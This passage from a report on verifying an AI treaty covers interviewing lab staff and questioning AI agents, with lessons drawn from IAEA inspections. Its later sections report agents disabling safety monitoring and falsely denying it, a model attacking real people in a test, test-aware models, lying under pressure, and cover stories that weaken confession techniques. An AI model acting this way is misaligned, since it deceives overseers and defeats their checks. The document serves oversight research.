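| Several people use the same unusual phrase | They took the same training course | Read the course material; see whether people chosen at random use the phrase |
| Someone explains the approval rule fluently but is vague about last week's approvals | She learned the rule but rarely approves anything | Ask about one approval that appears in the log |
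| Someone answers an accusation nobody has made | A lawyer warned her that the subject would come up | Ask how she prepared |
| Several people leave out the same event | None of them saw it, or a lawyer told them not to speculate | Ask each person what she was doing at the time |
| Someone repeatedly says she can't remember | She can't, or she has taken advice not to guess | Show her a record and ask again |

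Inspectors can check for coached answers by comparing them with the random interviews. Suppose all four engineers say that the lab has "a layered human gate" for training runs. If six of the eight people chosen at random use the same words, the phrase probably comes from a staff training slide. If only the four engineers use it, inspectors should ask each of them where she first heard it.

The treaty shouldn't forbid preparation altogether, because employees need to know their rights and which subjects are secret. The lab could give everyone the same written briefing, with a copy for the inspectors, and agree not to hold group rehearsals. Inspectors may ask who prepared a witness and who else was in the room, but they should not ask what her own lawyer told her. A determined lab could still rehearse its staff in secret, and if the coaching was good, inspectors might see no sign of it.

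### An hour with the manager

Baker and colleagues suggest protecting sensitive information by limiting interviews to a narrow scope agreed by both sides. At the invented lab, that scope could cover the subjects on the short list of questions about approvals that no state may refuse, plus who requested each run. Model design, training data, the contents of proposals and test results would be out of bounds. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes criminal penalties for staff who leak confidential information, but it is safer not to tell an inspector about a training method at all, because she can't forget it afterwards.

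The plan below is for the manager who approved the forty runs, seen alone or with her own lawyer.

| Minutes | What the inspector does |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Explains the agreed subjects, the protections and their limits, and the manager's right not to answer. Confirms her name and job. |
| 5–18 | "Please take me through Tuesday and Wednesday of last week. Leave out how any model works." Does not interrupt. |
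| 18–30 | "How does a request for a large run reach you? What do you open before you decide? Which request did you last turn down? Who or what else can approve a run in your name?" |
| 30–40 | "Please draw the route from an agent's request to the moment the chips start, and mark each point where a person has to act." Then: "Which proposal did you read last that week, and what did you do straight afterwards?" |
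| 40–52 | "Did you approve any runs on Tuesday night?" Then: "The log has approvals in your name at about two in the morning. How did they come about?" Only then shows her all forty entries and asks about the timing. |
| 52–60 | Reads back the main points and invites corrections. Asks which records or colleagues could confirm them, how she prepared, and whether she wants to add anything. |

If the manager says she approved the runs in one batch from home, inspectors can check her remote login. If she says she was asleep, a script or another person probably used her account, and the engineers' drawings may show which. If her drawing shows a person reviewing each run but the engineers' drawings show runs going straight from the agent to the chips, inspectors have found a discrepancy to pursue without asking how any model works.

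The engineers would get the same plan, with questions in the third part about who can change the approval step and who last changed it. People chosen at random would describe the last task they gave an agent. Everyone should get the full hour. If answering a question would reveal a secret, the inspector can usually rephrase it. For example, instead of "How does the agent decide to start a run?", which invites a technical explanation, the inspector can ask "Who gave the agent permission to start a run?", which needs only a name.

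After the interview, two inspectors should separately review the recording and mark each factual claim as confirmed, contradicted or impossible to check. They should not score the manager's honesty.

### AI interviewers

An AI interviewer might put the same questions to 500 people more consistently than five teams of inspectors would. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with either a trained person or a small AI model. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and obtained about 65% more text. The researchers found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, although with so few students they could not rule out a gap of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. They ran the model on their own hardware. An inspectorate would have to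 do the same, because no lab would want its staff's answers to pass through a competitor's servers.

AI interviewers aren't automatically consistent. On the first day of that experiment the AI repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded four interviews and revised the system. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an AI questioned 571 people in Germany about migration. In testing, the newly released GPT-5 wandered off the subject and asked too many follow-up questions, so the team went back to the older GPT-4o. An inspectorate would need to keep the same version of its interviewer for a whole round of inspections and test any replacement beforehand.

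In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) used a customised ChatGPT to interview 66 software practitioners and students in Brazil. Sixty felt comfortable, but 19 complained of generic questions and 18 of a lack of depth. The researchers received the AI's summaries instead of full transcripts and did not measure how accurate the summaries were. Inspectors would need the transcripts, because their findings may depend on the exact wording of an answer.

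None of these people had a treaty violation to hide. It would be most sensible to use an AI interviewer for a first round, where all 500 researchers answer, in their preferred language, the same ten factual questions, such as when they last gave an agent a task and who checked the result. Software could compare the answers with the logs, and human inspectors would interview people whose answers didn't match. The researchers should answer in a supervised room, or some will have their own AI write the replies.

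The AI should not try to detect lies, because most of the people it flagged would be honest. If five of the 500 interviewees were lying and it judged everyone with 74.4% accuracy, it would flag about 130 people, of whom about four would be liars.

An employee may also wonder who built the AI model questioning her and what data it will keep. The inspectorate could let both governments examine the model before use, and wipe its memory after inspectors save the transcripts. Even then, some people will be more willing to confide in a human interviewer and others in a computer.

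AI could also help train human inspectors. Li, Granhag and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Model Based AI Suspects*, report preliminary evidence that interviewers who practise strategic use of evidence on AI-simulated suspects carry the skill over to interviews with mock suspects. An inspectorate could have a model play the manager, sometimes honestly and sometimes deceptively, and let new inspectors question her many times before they interview a real manager.

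## How the IAEA rebuilt past nuclear programmes from testimony

Once inspectors have marked each claim from an interview as confirmed, contradicted or impossible to check, they still have to work out what happened. The IAEA has done this for whole weapons programmes in Iraq, South Africa, Libya and Iran. It questioned insiders in each country but never relied on their answers alone.

### Correct and complete

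IAEA inspectors distinguish a correct declaration from a complete one. In PNNL's recorded discussion, a former official explains that a declaration is correct if the state has what it lists, and complete if it has left nothing out. Staff can help inspectors check correctness by showing them where things are, but they are less help in checking completeness, because a scientist may not know about an undeclared site.

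UNMOVIC told the Security Council in February 2003 that settling its open questions about Iraq would take documents, testimony from participants or physical evidence. Physical evidence can mislead too. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in the inspections in Iraq, South Africa and Libya, reports in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that contaminated samples at the IAEA led to false accusations against Iraq.

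For uranium, inspectors can also do some arithmetic. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the form that bombs need, and all the uranium-235 that enters the plant has to end up somewhere:

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in waste + losses

Suppose a plant has used 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.30% uranium-235 and nothing is lost, the plant should have made about 458 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. If the waste contains 0.35%, the figure is about 403 kg. The difference contains about 50 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA assumes a state could make a bomb with half that amount. A small error in old waste records can therefore make it look as if a state has hidden enough uranium for a weapon, or conceal that it has, so inspectors need the plant's operators to explain what the records mean.

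### Iraq, 1991–1998

Iraq's first declaration in 1991 was a few paragraphs long and covered only what the IAEA already knew. According to an early account in the IAEA's bulletin, Iraqi staff at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear site, helped inspectors measure the declared material. They did not volunteer information about the secret programme. Inspectors had the right to question anyone, but Kelley says the Iraqis refused to give complete and truthful answers to most technical questions until about 1995.

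The deadlock ended in September 1991, when inspectors raided two office buildings and found documents that included progress reports on the weapons programme. According to FAS, Iraqi officials seized most of the documents from the first raid, kept them for about six hours and later said they had removed some. In the second raid, the next day, the inspectors refused to hand over what they found and spent several days in a car park until Iraq let them leave with it.

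More papers appeared in 1995, after the man who had run the programme defected. They described the role of Iraq's general intelligence service. Iraqi officials denied that role until inspectors showed them copies of the papers, according to an IAEA briefing published by the United Nations (1997).

The same briefing says that in May 1997 Iraq volunteered the existence of a high-level committee. When inspectors asked about it, Jaffar, the scientist who had led much of the nuclear work, said he needed clearance to answer because the deputy prime minister was its chairman. Iraq then claimed that the committee had never existed. The IAEA was reluctant to accept this because such a committee might still be directing the concealment. Talking to Iraqis had given the IAEA a lead that it could not confirm, though Iraq could not easily retract it.

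Iraqis also described destroying and hiding equipment. Another IAEA report published by the United Nations describes how inspectors checked these accounts on the ground, including by searching two sites south of Lake Tharthar.

The inspectors caused some of their own difficulties. They feared that the Security Council might end their mission early, so they destroyed centrifuge parts and buildings before studying them properly. When they later asked what the items had been for, Iraqis often replied that the inspectors had destroyed them and should know. Inspectors had also labelled buildings with numbers from American maps. The Iraqis used these numbers in their answers, then refused to say how they matched the numbers in Iraq's own documents. An inspector at an AI lab could make the same mistake by inventing her own names for research agents and training runs. She should use the lab's names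 and ask early for a list of any that have changed.

Iraq submitted a draft of its full declaration in March 1996 and was still amending it in August 1997. The inspections took 5,057 person-days, excluding routine monitoring, according to a paper circulated by the IAEA. In 1998 the IAEA reported no significant discrepancies between the declaration and its own "technically coherent picture" of the programme. It added that some uncertainty was inevitable in any attempt to prove that a country had no easily hidden items. That caution proved justified in 2014, when some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds turned up in Mosul, though they did not amount to a weapons programme. By the time inspectors returned in 2002, the IAEA knew the old programme well enough to use its 17 formal interviews mainly to check whether anyone had restarted it.

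### South Africa from 1993

President F. W. de Klerk announced on 24 March 1993 that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It had made six devices and part of a seventh. His government invited the IAEA to check, but had finished destroying most of the programme's classified documents the day before the announcement.

According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team built its history of South Africa's programme from official documents, surviving records and interviews with the principal staff. Kelley writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that inspectors could interview the people they wanted but could not ask about foreign suppliers or the military systems for delivering the bombs. People occasionally discussed both subjects in private. Kelley, the only IAEA employee with a clearance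 for weapons design, conducted all the interviews that revealed design details and gave the IAEA only a summary of what he learned.

Accounting for the uranium took far more work than accounting for the weapons. In 1992 the IAEA found an apparent gap in the uranium-235 balance at the plant that made the bomb material. The operators had kept 15 years of records, and inspectors went through many thousands of them and asked officials about particular periods when the plant was running or shut down. One inspector recalls in the PNNL discussion that they recreated the plant's operations with hand calculators. Laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, dated ink and paper samples from the records and agreed that they were genuine. The gap shrank until the IAEA judged the plant's output consistent with the uranium it had used.

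Inspectors checked the weapons by comparing the log books for each device with the lists of dismantled parts, then comparing the numbers on the surviving parts with both. They had to take some things largely on trust, because nobody had recorded how the first device was dismantled or how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into experiments. Staff explained that they had regarded such uranium as ordinary metal.

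People can still disagree about motives and causes after a successful reconstruction. South Africa finished a prototype weapon in 1982 but no qualified production model until 1987. The IAEA attributed the delay largely to a rigorous programme of safety and security engineering. Kelley blames a serious safety defect, which a dummy test revealed in about 1982, and says that other histories have ignored or covered up the gap. The two explanations are compatible, but Kelley's gives a much worse impression of the programme, and nobody could have judged which was fairer from a list of parts and dates.

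The IAEA made three main visits in 1993, and the scope of South Africa's weapons programme was clear within about six months. The agency did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

The IAEA lost most of its records of the visits to South Africa. Staff found some of them in 2008, but a file clerk then destroyed them. Inspectors had also burned truckloads of South African weapons papers in the desert so that nobody could use them. Kelley had to write his history largely from memory, nearly three decades later. An AI inspectorate would need to keep its interview records for at least as long as anyone might want to reopen a case, and store a second copy elsewhere.

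### Libya, 2003–2004

Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, after Western governments had intercepted a shipment of parts for uranium centrifuges. It also revealed that it had been supplied with drawings of a nuclear bomb from Pakistan. Libyan officials said they had never looked at the drawings or made plans from them.

Kelley and a French weapons engineer had one day to study the drawings before handing them to Britain and the United States. They listed the equipment and materials Libya would have needed to build the bomb, such as machine tools and high explosives, and then looked for them. Over about 30 person-days they visited some 20 facilities, including universities, missile factories and explosives plants. They found furnaces at missile factories that Libya could have adapted to melt uranium, but no sign that anyone was using them for a weapon.

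Looking for the things a project would have required is a good way to test a claim that it never happened, though it can't show that nobody ever opened the drawings. If an AI lab has a description of a forbidden training method in its files and says it never used the method, inspectors could similarly list the code, data and computing power the method would require, and look for those.

Inspectors agreed their requests verbally with the Libyan science board that had run the programme, and senior officials usually approved them overnight. The board also helped choose the sites, and Libyan government drivers took the inspectors there, so surprise visits were impossible. Everything Libya declared was within about 100 km of Tripoli. The inspectors noticed this but had no outside information about where else to look.

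By meeting people in person, the inspectors learned that the senior managers of the missile and nuclear programmes knew each other and did not get on, because they competed for money. Some nuclear officials left meetings when the missile staff arrived. The few available documents would probably not have shown this rivalry, which Kelley says helped the inspectors see that the two programmes were largely separate.

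Libya never handed over the political and financial documents the inspectors asked for, apparently because they would have exposed corruption. It also stopped cooperating soon after Washington and London agreed that it had made great progress and they lifted sanctions. The IAEA took until September 2008 to close its remaining questions about Libya's nuclear material.

### Iran and the 2015 assessment

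Iran denied having had a weapons programme, so its officials could not describe one without contradicting their government. In 2010 the Security Council required Iran to give the IAEA access to all the people the agency asked for. But during the 2015 nuclear negotiations, a former UN weapons inspector wrote in an essay carried by ZNetwork that Iran insisted its nuclear scientists were off-limits. The IAEA mostly got written explanations and meetings with experts its report does not name.

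The IAEA set out its suspicions about Iran's nuclear programme in 2011, under 12 headings. It considered its information credible overall because independent sources agreed on the technical content, the people and organisations involved, and the dates. The IAEA and Iran held ten rounds of talks in 2012 and 2013 but could not even agree on how to discuss the suspicions. Under a plan signed in July 2015, Iran sent written answers in August, the IAEA replied with questions in September, and the two sides held about a week of meetings.

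The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes how some of Iran's answers fared:

- Iran said it had developed fast-acting detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and listed five accidents. The IAEA found that they did not fit the dates and had nothing to do with the detonator work. Iran then listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator.
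- Iran confirmed that a foreign weapons expert had been in the country between 1996 and 2001, but said he had worked on making tiny diamonds.
- Iran said that a building at Parchin, a military complex, had always stored chemicals for explosives. Samples contained none of the traces the IAEA would have expected, and satellite images indicated that there had been a large cylinder at the site in 2000. Since the IAEA first asked to visit in 2012, Iran had refurbished the building, demolished others nearby and scraped the ground.
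- Iran would not discuss its computer modelling of high explosives, because it said the work had conventional military uses.

Iran confirmed much of what the IAEA believed about how the relevant organisations were structured, but denied what they were for. The IAEA concluded that Iran had coordinated a range of work relevant to a nuclear bomb until the end of 2003 and continued some of it afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, according to the closing summary reproduced in The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* objects that on most of the 12 issues the IAEA had learned little from Iran and just repeated its evidence from 2011. This seems fair, although Iran's answers about detonators and Parchin were informative because they did not hold up when the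 IAEA checked them.

The IAEA later changed part of its 2015 "final" assessment, which had found no sign of an undeclared supply of nuclear material beyond what Iran had already admitted. In April 2018 Israel displayed documents its agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran, including files on the project whose existence Iran had denied in 2015. The next day the IAEA (2018) restated its earlier findings. But from 2019 inspectors found traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared, and in May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a structured secret programme until the early 2000s. Israeli attacks have since killed some of the scientists who could have explained the traces.

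### What cooperation is worth

South African and Libyan staff could talk about their work because their governments had renounced it, but they were still protecting suppliers who had broken sanctions and officials who had taken bribes. As with the Iraqi refusals of 2003, their silence on some subjects did not mean that a weapons programme was continuing. An AI lab's staff might similarly avoid questions about a second cluster because the company had bought its chips through a smuggler before the treaty existed.

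Cooperation also makes an honest account much easier to confirm, but it helps inspectors less in detecting a dishonest one. Libya let inspectors into almost every place they asked to see, but they still depended on Libya to tell them which places to ask about.

Unlike the programmes in all four cases, an inspected AI lab would still be running, so inspectors could watch an engineer use the approval software today before asking her how it worked in March. But she would still have a job and unvested shares to protect. South Africa had built its weapons before it joined the treaty that bars most countries from having them, so it could describe them without admitting to a violation. A lab that had already broken an AI treaty could not do that, so the treaty might offer leniency for violations that a lab declares within, say, six months. Libya's example suggests that the lab should not get full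 leniency until inspectors have finished checking.

### Chips and logs instead of uranium

At an AI lab, the closest equivalent to a uranium balance is a balance of computing time. Suppose the invented lab has 10,000 H100 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If declared jobs account for 6.5 million and idle time and repairs for 0.5 million, 0.2 million are unaccounted for. That is less than 3% of the total, but it would be enough for 74 undeclared runs at the draft treaty's threshold for official approval, which sixteen chips reach in about a week.

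As in South Africa, inspectors would have to ask the operators to account for the missing computing time. Failed jobs and badly configured software might explain all of it. Physical evidence would help less than it did with uranium, because a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that trained a permitted model. Electricity readings can show that the chips were busy but can't easily show what they were doing.

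Logs and code are also easier to alter than enriched uranium is to hide. The inspector who reviewed the South African records trusted them partly because they showed the operators' individual quirks, which he thought nobody could fake. A lab's own AI could probably imitate its engineers' quirks across years of messages. A better safeguard would be for the lab to send the inspectorate a cryptographic hash of its logs every day. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The inspectorate would learn nothing about the contents, but could tell later whether the lab had altered or deleted anything. It could not tell whether the logs were true when the lab made them, so inspectors would still need to question people.

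After burning South Africa's papers, the inspectors acknowledged that they could not be sure no copies existed. A model or a training method is even easier to copy, so inspectors could rarely confirm that a lab had got rid of one. The IAEA regretted destroying evidence too early in Iraq, even though it knew there that the centrifuges were gone. It therefore makes more sense for the treaty to require labs to keep old logs, code and models under seal until inspectors have finished with them.

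### Who approved run 17?

Suppose inspectors at the invented lab pick run 17 of the forty and try to find out who approved it. The log shows an approval in the manager's name at two on Wednesday morning. The manager says she approved it before leaving the office on Tuesday. An engineer says the manager's deputy approved it, and that he heard the deputy announce this at a meeting on Tuesday afternoon.

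Before questioning anyone again, the inspectors write down what other records would contain under each explanation.

| Explanation | What inspectors would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The manager approved it on Tuesday and the software entered it later | An approval waiting in a queue since Tuesday |
| The deputy used her account | A login to her account from his computer |
| A script approved it | No login at two o'clock, and code that enters approvals automatically |

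The hashes match, so nobody has edited the logs since. There was no queue, and nobody logged in to the manager's account after 6:10 p.m. on Tuesday. The approval software contains a script that enters approvals in her name at 2 a.m. every night. So the script approved run 17, and both witnesses appear to be wrong.

The proposal's history complicates this, because it shows that the manager had the proposal open for eleven minutes on Tuesday afternoon and that the deputy never opened it. Inspectors question the two separately, at the same time. The manager says she read the proposal and told the deputy it could go ahead. The deputy remembers her telling him this and remembers passing it on at the meeting. The engineer was repeating what he had heard from the deputy, so his account is independent evidence only of the announcement.

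A person probably decided that run 17 could start, although the recorded approval was not hers. Whether that satisfies the treaty depends on its definition of approval. The other runs are the bigger problem. The manager opened eight of the other 39 proposals, and there is no record of anyone opening the remaining 31. She might have read them on paper or on a personal laptop, so inspectors should ask her what three or four of them were about.

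If she can't say, the inspectors can report that the script approved all forty runs and that they found no evidence of human review for 31. They should list her probable review of run 17 separately, since it rests on eleven minutes of access and two people's memories. The inspectors still don't know why the engineers wrote the script. The code doesn't show their reason, and the four of them may have agreed on what to say.

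## Questioning a lab's AI agents

The four engineers may have agreed on a reason to give for writing the approval script. If one of them had a research agent write the code, inspectors could question the agent, which has no job, shares or visa to lose. But the lab trained the agent and writes its instructions, and the agent probably remembers nothing about the script.

### Records instead of memory

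Working on a task does not normally change the AI model behind a research agent, so all that remains when a session ends is the transcript, the code and any notes the agent saved. On a long job, the agent may have to summarise its progress from time to time and continue from the summary.

If inspectors ask a model about a script from last March, it can only interpret records that the inspectors could read themselves, so they should read those records first. The engineer's original request might have been "approve these automatically until the review page is fixed" or "make it look as if she approved them", and either would reveal more about his motive than anything the model could add.

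AI companies can have hundreds of millions of these records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed, and the search confirmed four incidents. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three. Anthropic noticed, while collecting material for METR, that the earlier search had missed some transcripts. Inspectors could ask a lab to run a similar search for unapproved training runs, but they should find out which records it leaves out.

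The lab also has to keep the records. The Next Web reports that fifteen US state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from an incident in which its models hacked another company, Hugging Face. The order covers notes that agents left for future versions of themselves. A treaty would need a similar rule for notes, transcripts and models, because labs replace their models every few months.

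### Preparing the model

Inspectors need to know that they are questioning the model that did the work. The lab could add a hash of each model to the daily hashes of its logs, so that inspectors could tell whether anyone had altered the model since March. They could then rerun part of the recorded session and compare the output with the transcript. A model's output normally varies between runs, but Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a secure area of the chip to show that the model being examined is the one in everyday use, but they warned in 2024 that existing chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

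Inspectors may have to identify several models, because agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. The agent that received the engineer's request may not be the one that wrote the script.

The lab's instructions matter as much as the model. For example, the lab might have instructed it never to discuss approvals. Inspectors should see the full instructions that applied in March and question the model twice, first with those instructions and then with short, neutral ones of their own. If the answers differ, the lab's instructions are probably influencing them. However, changing the instructions doesn't undo anything the lab has trained the model to do.

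The inspectors then give the model the session's records up to the moment that interests them, but don't share their own theory of what happened. Any commands it issues should go to a simulation, not to the lab's chips.

Inspectors can copy a model and question the copies separately. Once they have shown a manager a log of approvals, they can't find out what she would have said without seeing it. With a model, they can show the log to one copy and withhold it from another. They can also ask ten copies the same question in ten different wordings, without any copy having information about the others.

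However, copies that agree with each other do not corroborate each other. If each copy independently misread the records 30% of the time, a majority of 11 copies would be wrong only about 8% of the time. But if the records mislead every copy in the same way, or the lab has trained the model to give a false account, all 11 will be wrong. Inspectors should therefore count the copies as one witness, as they would a group of engineers who had rehearsed a story.

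### What an agent says and what it does

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has already questioned a model about an incident in roughly this way. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe the investigation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the summary that the model would have continued working from, and added evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. Some copies of the model then continued the task in a simulation, while others answered direct questions.

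After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would do harm and was outside the scope of the test. But even after 16 additions, every copy that continued the task still attacked. When the investigators also added an explicit order not to attack, 3 of 25 copies attacked anyway. Six of the seven models in this experiment, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when investigators asked only whether the target was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

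An inspector who asks an agent whether it would start a large run without approval learns little if it says no. She would learn more by recreating the situation. Suppose the transcript from March is missing, and the engineer says he only asked the agent to speed up the approval queue and it decided by itself to skip the manager. Inspectors could give that request to 50 copies of the agent, along with the code as it stood at the time. If 45 of them skip the manager, his account is plausible. If none do, inspectors have reason to question him further.

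Asking an agent for its reasons is less useful. In the simulated runs where models attacked, their written reasoning considered possible harm only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. In the rest of those runs, the reasoning never mentioned harm, so if an inspector asked how the model had weighed it, the model would probably make up an answer. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for attacking. For example, it often inferred that its target was an AI agent because the target's files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have.

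An agent can also be wrong because somebody misinformed it. In the four incidents Anthropic reviewed, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. If an inspector had asked whether it had been online, it could have given a false answer by faithfully repeating its instructions.

The investigation also suggests a way to protect secrets. An agent may have read more of the lab's code than any single engineer, and inspectors can question it for as long as they like, so the lab will want strict limits. The institute and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers from each organisation could study the full transcripts, while a larger group could see redacted versions. Inspectors could adopt the same arrangement and question the agent on the lab's own machines.

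### Models that suspect a test

A recreated situation is less informative if the model recognises it as one. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5, the only model that did not attack, more often reasoned that it might be in a test of its behaviour, and they thought this partly explained why it did better than earlier Claude models. In a larger set of simulated tests, they again found that newer Anthropic models were more aware than older ones that they might be in a test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems appear to be weakening.

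Because inspectors can't easily hide that an inspection is a test, they should give less weight to good behaviour in a recreated situation than to bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because some models' output describes real use as a simulation.

At the invented lab, the 50 copies might all keep the manager in the process because they suspect a test, which would make the engineer look like a liar. Inspectors could guard against this by also recreating some ordinary sessions from March whose results they know. If the copies are much more cautious in those sessions than the agents were in March, inspectors can learn little about the engineer from the experiment.

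### Training models to confess

A lab or an inspectorate might make agents better witnesses by training them to admit things. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half, the model answered a school-level question wrongly and admitted it when asked, and in the other half it answered correctly and confirmed that. The researchers then gave it longer tasks of a different kind, with instructions it was to keep secret. In one task, it had to book flights for a group of visitors, and its secret instruction was to choose an expensive airline every time.

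They scored the model's answers using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's admissions that are true, and recall is the share of secret objectives that it admits. GPT-4.1 scored 0 before this training because it never admitted a secret objective. Afterwards, its average score was 0.98, and it made false admissions in at most 1% of the sessions where it had no secret objective. These results correspond to admitting about 97% of the secret objectives.

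An admission from the trained model would multiply the odds that it has a secret objective by nearly 100, by the same rule that applied to refusals in Iraq. The untrained model's denials provided no evidence, because it denied having a secret objective whether or not it had one.

Like a polygraph, even the trained model would be a poor way to screen a whole lab. If ten of 10,000 sessions had secret instructions, inspectors could expect about ten true admissions and up to 100 false ones. The model would be more useful for sessions that already looked suspicious, such as the one that produced the approval script.

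Getting the model to describe its objective was harder than getting it to admit having one. Li and colleagues questioned the model ten times about each session and kept the details that appeared in at least half of the interviews. They recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. Starting with a multiple-choice question and moving on to open ones worked best, while starting with open questions led to more denials and refusals. This is the reverse of the order that suits the manager. Asking whether the model had done harm was less effective than asking about secret objectives.

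The model also admitted to secret instructions that it had failed to carry out. An admission could therefore reveal what somebody had told an agent to do, but inspectors would still need the logs to find out whether the agent had done it.

In another version of the experiment, an ordinary GPT-4.1 did the tasks, and the trained model answered questions about the transcripts as if the work had been its own. It detected secret objectives nearly as well but recovered fewer details. This method is probably more practical for an inspection, because nobody would have to retrain the agents the lab uses.

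A lab could prepare a model for questioning by giving it a cover story. Li and colleagues tested this by adding an innocent second objective that the model could mention if it accidentally revealed something. The trained GPT-4.1 revealed as much as it had without the cover story in three of the four tasks. They also tried another technique on Claude Sonnet 4, which had recovered every detail when there was no cover story. When there was one, the technique did 40% to 48% worse in three of the tasks.

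All these secrets were in the models' instructions. A model might be unable to describe a goal it picked up during training, and Li and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to such goals.

### Secrets a model was trained to keep

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied secrets that a lab builds into a model. They trained models to use a piece of information but deny knowing it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed coded instructions, and a third adapted its advice to the user's gender. A smaller AI model then tried to guess the secret with the help of various questioning techniques.

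The best techniques revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three cases, but they needed more control over the conversation than an ordinary chat window allows. Direct questions about the secret word rarely worked with any technique. Examining the model's internal activity also helped with the other two secrets, but less.

If the invented lab trained its agents never to mention the second cluster, these techniques might uncover the name of a building or a storage account. A treaty should therefore give inspectors fuller access to the model than the lab's customers have. But the experiments used fairly small models and simple secrets, each taught in one round of training. A lab hiding a treaty violation would presumably train its model more thoroughly and could test it against the published techniques before the inspectors arrived.

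### Lying under pressure

A model may also lie without any special training. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy. It establishes what a model believes, then pressures it and checks whether it contradicts that belief, so a model that sincerely repeats a mistake counts as honest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's six types of pressure, which cover more than 1,500 examples. In one type, the instructions privately give the model facts and encourage it to tell the user something else, much as a lab might brief an agent before an inspection. Another tests whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already told.

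In March 2025, no model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Some of the other cases may have been evasions rather than lies. Larger models knew more facts but were no more honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a similar test from that July, in which about 83% of the models lied under pressure. This is the share of models that lied, not the share of answers that were lies.

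The models in both tests are well out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current research agent would lie. The finding about size is more worrying for inspectors, who might otherwise assume that more capable agents are more truthful.

### A false denial at OpenAI

A much more recent model gave a misleading answer during real work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October. In the first, on 3 October, an agent turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) explains that the agent truthfully told the researcher it had sent no messages, but did not mention that it had turned off the alerts.

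OpenAI discovered the second incident on 6 October. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra was moving a program to a new setup and removed the program's safety monitoring, although another agent had told it not to. It then reported that the work was finished and did not mention the monitoring. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why the agents weakened the monitoring. It plans to test agents on paired tasks, rerun them from the same point to see how often they weaken it again, and examine the models' internal activity, all of which an inspectorate would also want to do.

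The user asked the right question soon after the event, and the agent still gave a false denial. It might have lied, or it might have lost track of what it and its helper had changed. An inspector could not have told which from the answer, but she could have found the missing monitor by looking at the code. If a research agent says that the lab's approval step is intact, inspectors should still inspect the approval software.

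### When a statement counts as evidence

An agent's answers are mostly useful to inspectors as leads. If a copy of the agent says that the engineer kept an earlier version of the script in a particular folder, inspectors can look there. If they find the earlier version, their report can cite the file and needn't mention the agent. If they find nothing, the agent may have made the folder up, or somebody may have emptied it, and the hashes might show which.

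Inspectors should distinguish what an agent said at the time from what a copy of it says later. Suppose a transcript from March shows that the agent warned an engineer about his script, "This will approve runs that nobody has read", and he replied, "That's fine." If the transcript is authentic, it is good evidence that he knew what the script would do. If a copy of the agent says in December that he must have known, its opinion is no stronger evidence than the records it has just read.

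An agent's behaviour can also be evidence in its own right if the treaty has a rule about how agents behave. If agents must refuse to start large runs without human approval, and 30 of 50 copies start one in a simulation, the lab has a faulty agent. Inspectors would still have to check whether it had started any real runs.

Inspectors should never drop a line of inquiry just because an agent denies a violation. They could give the denial some weight if the same model had reliably admitted known violations when they tested it, but the lab might have trained it to admit those and conceal others.

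### Agents that report violations

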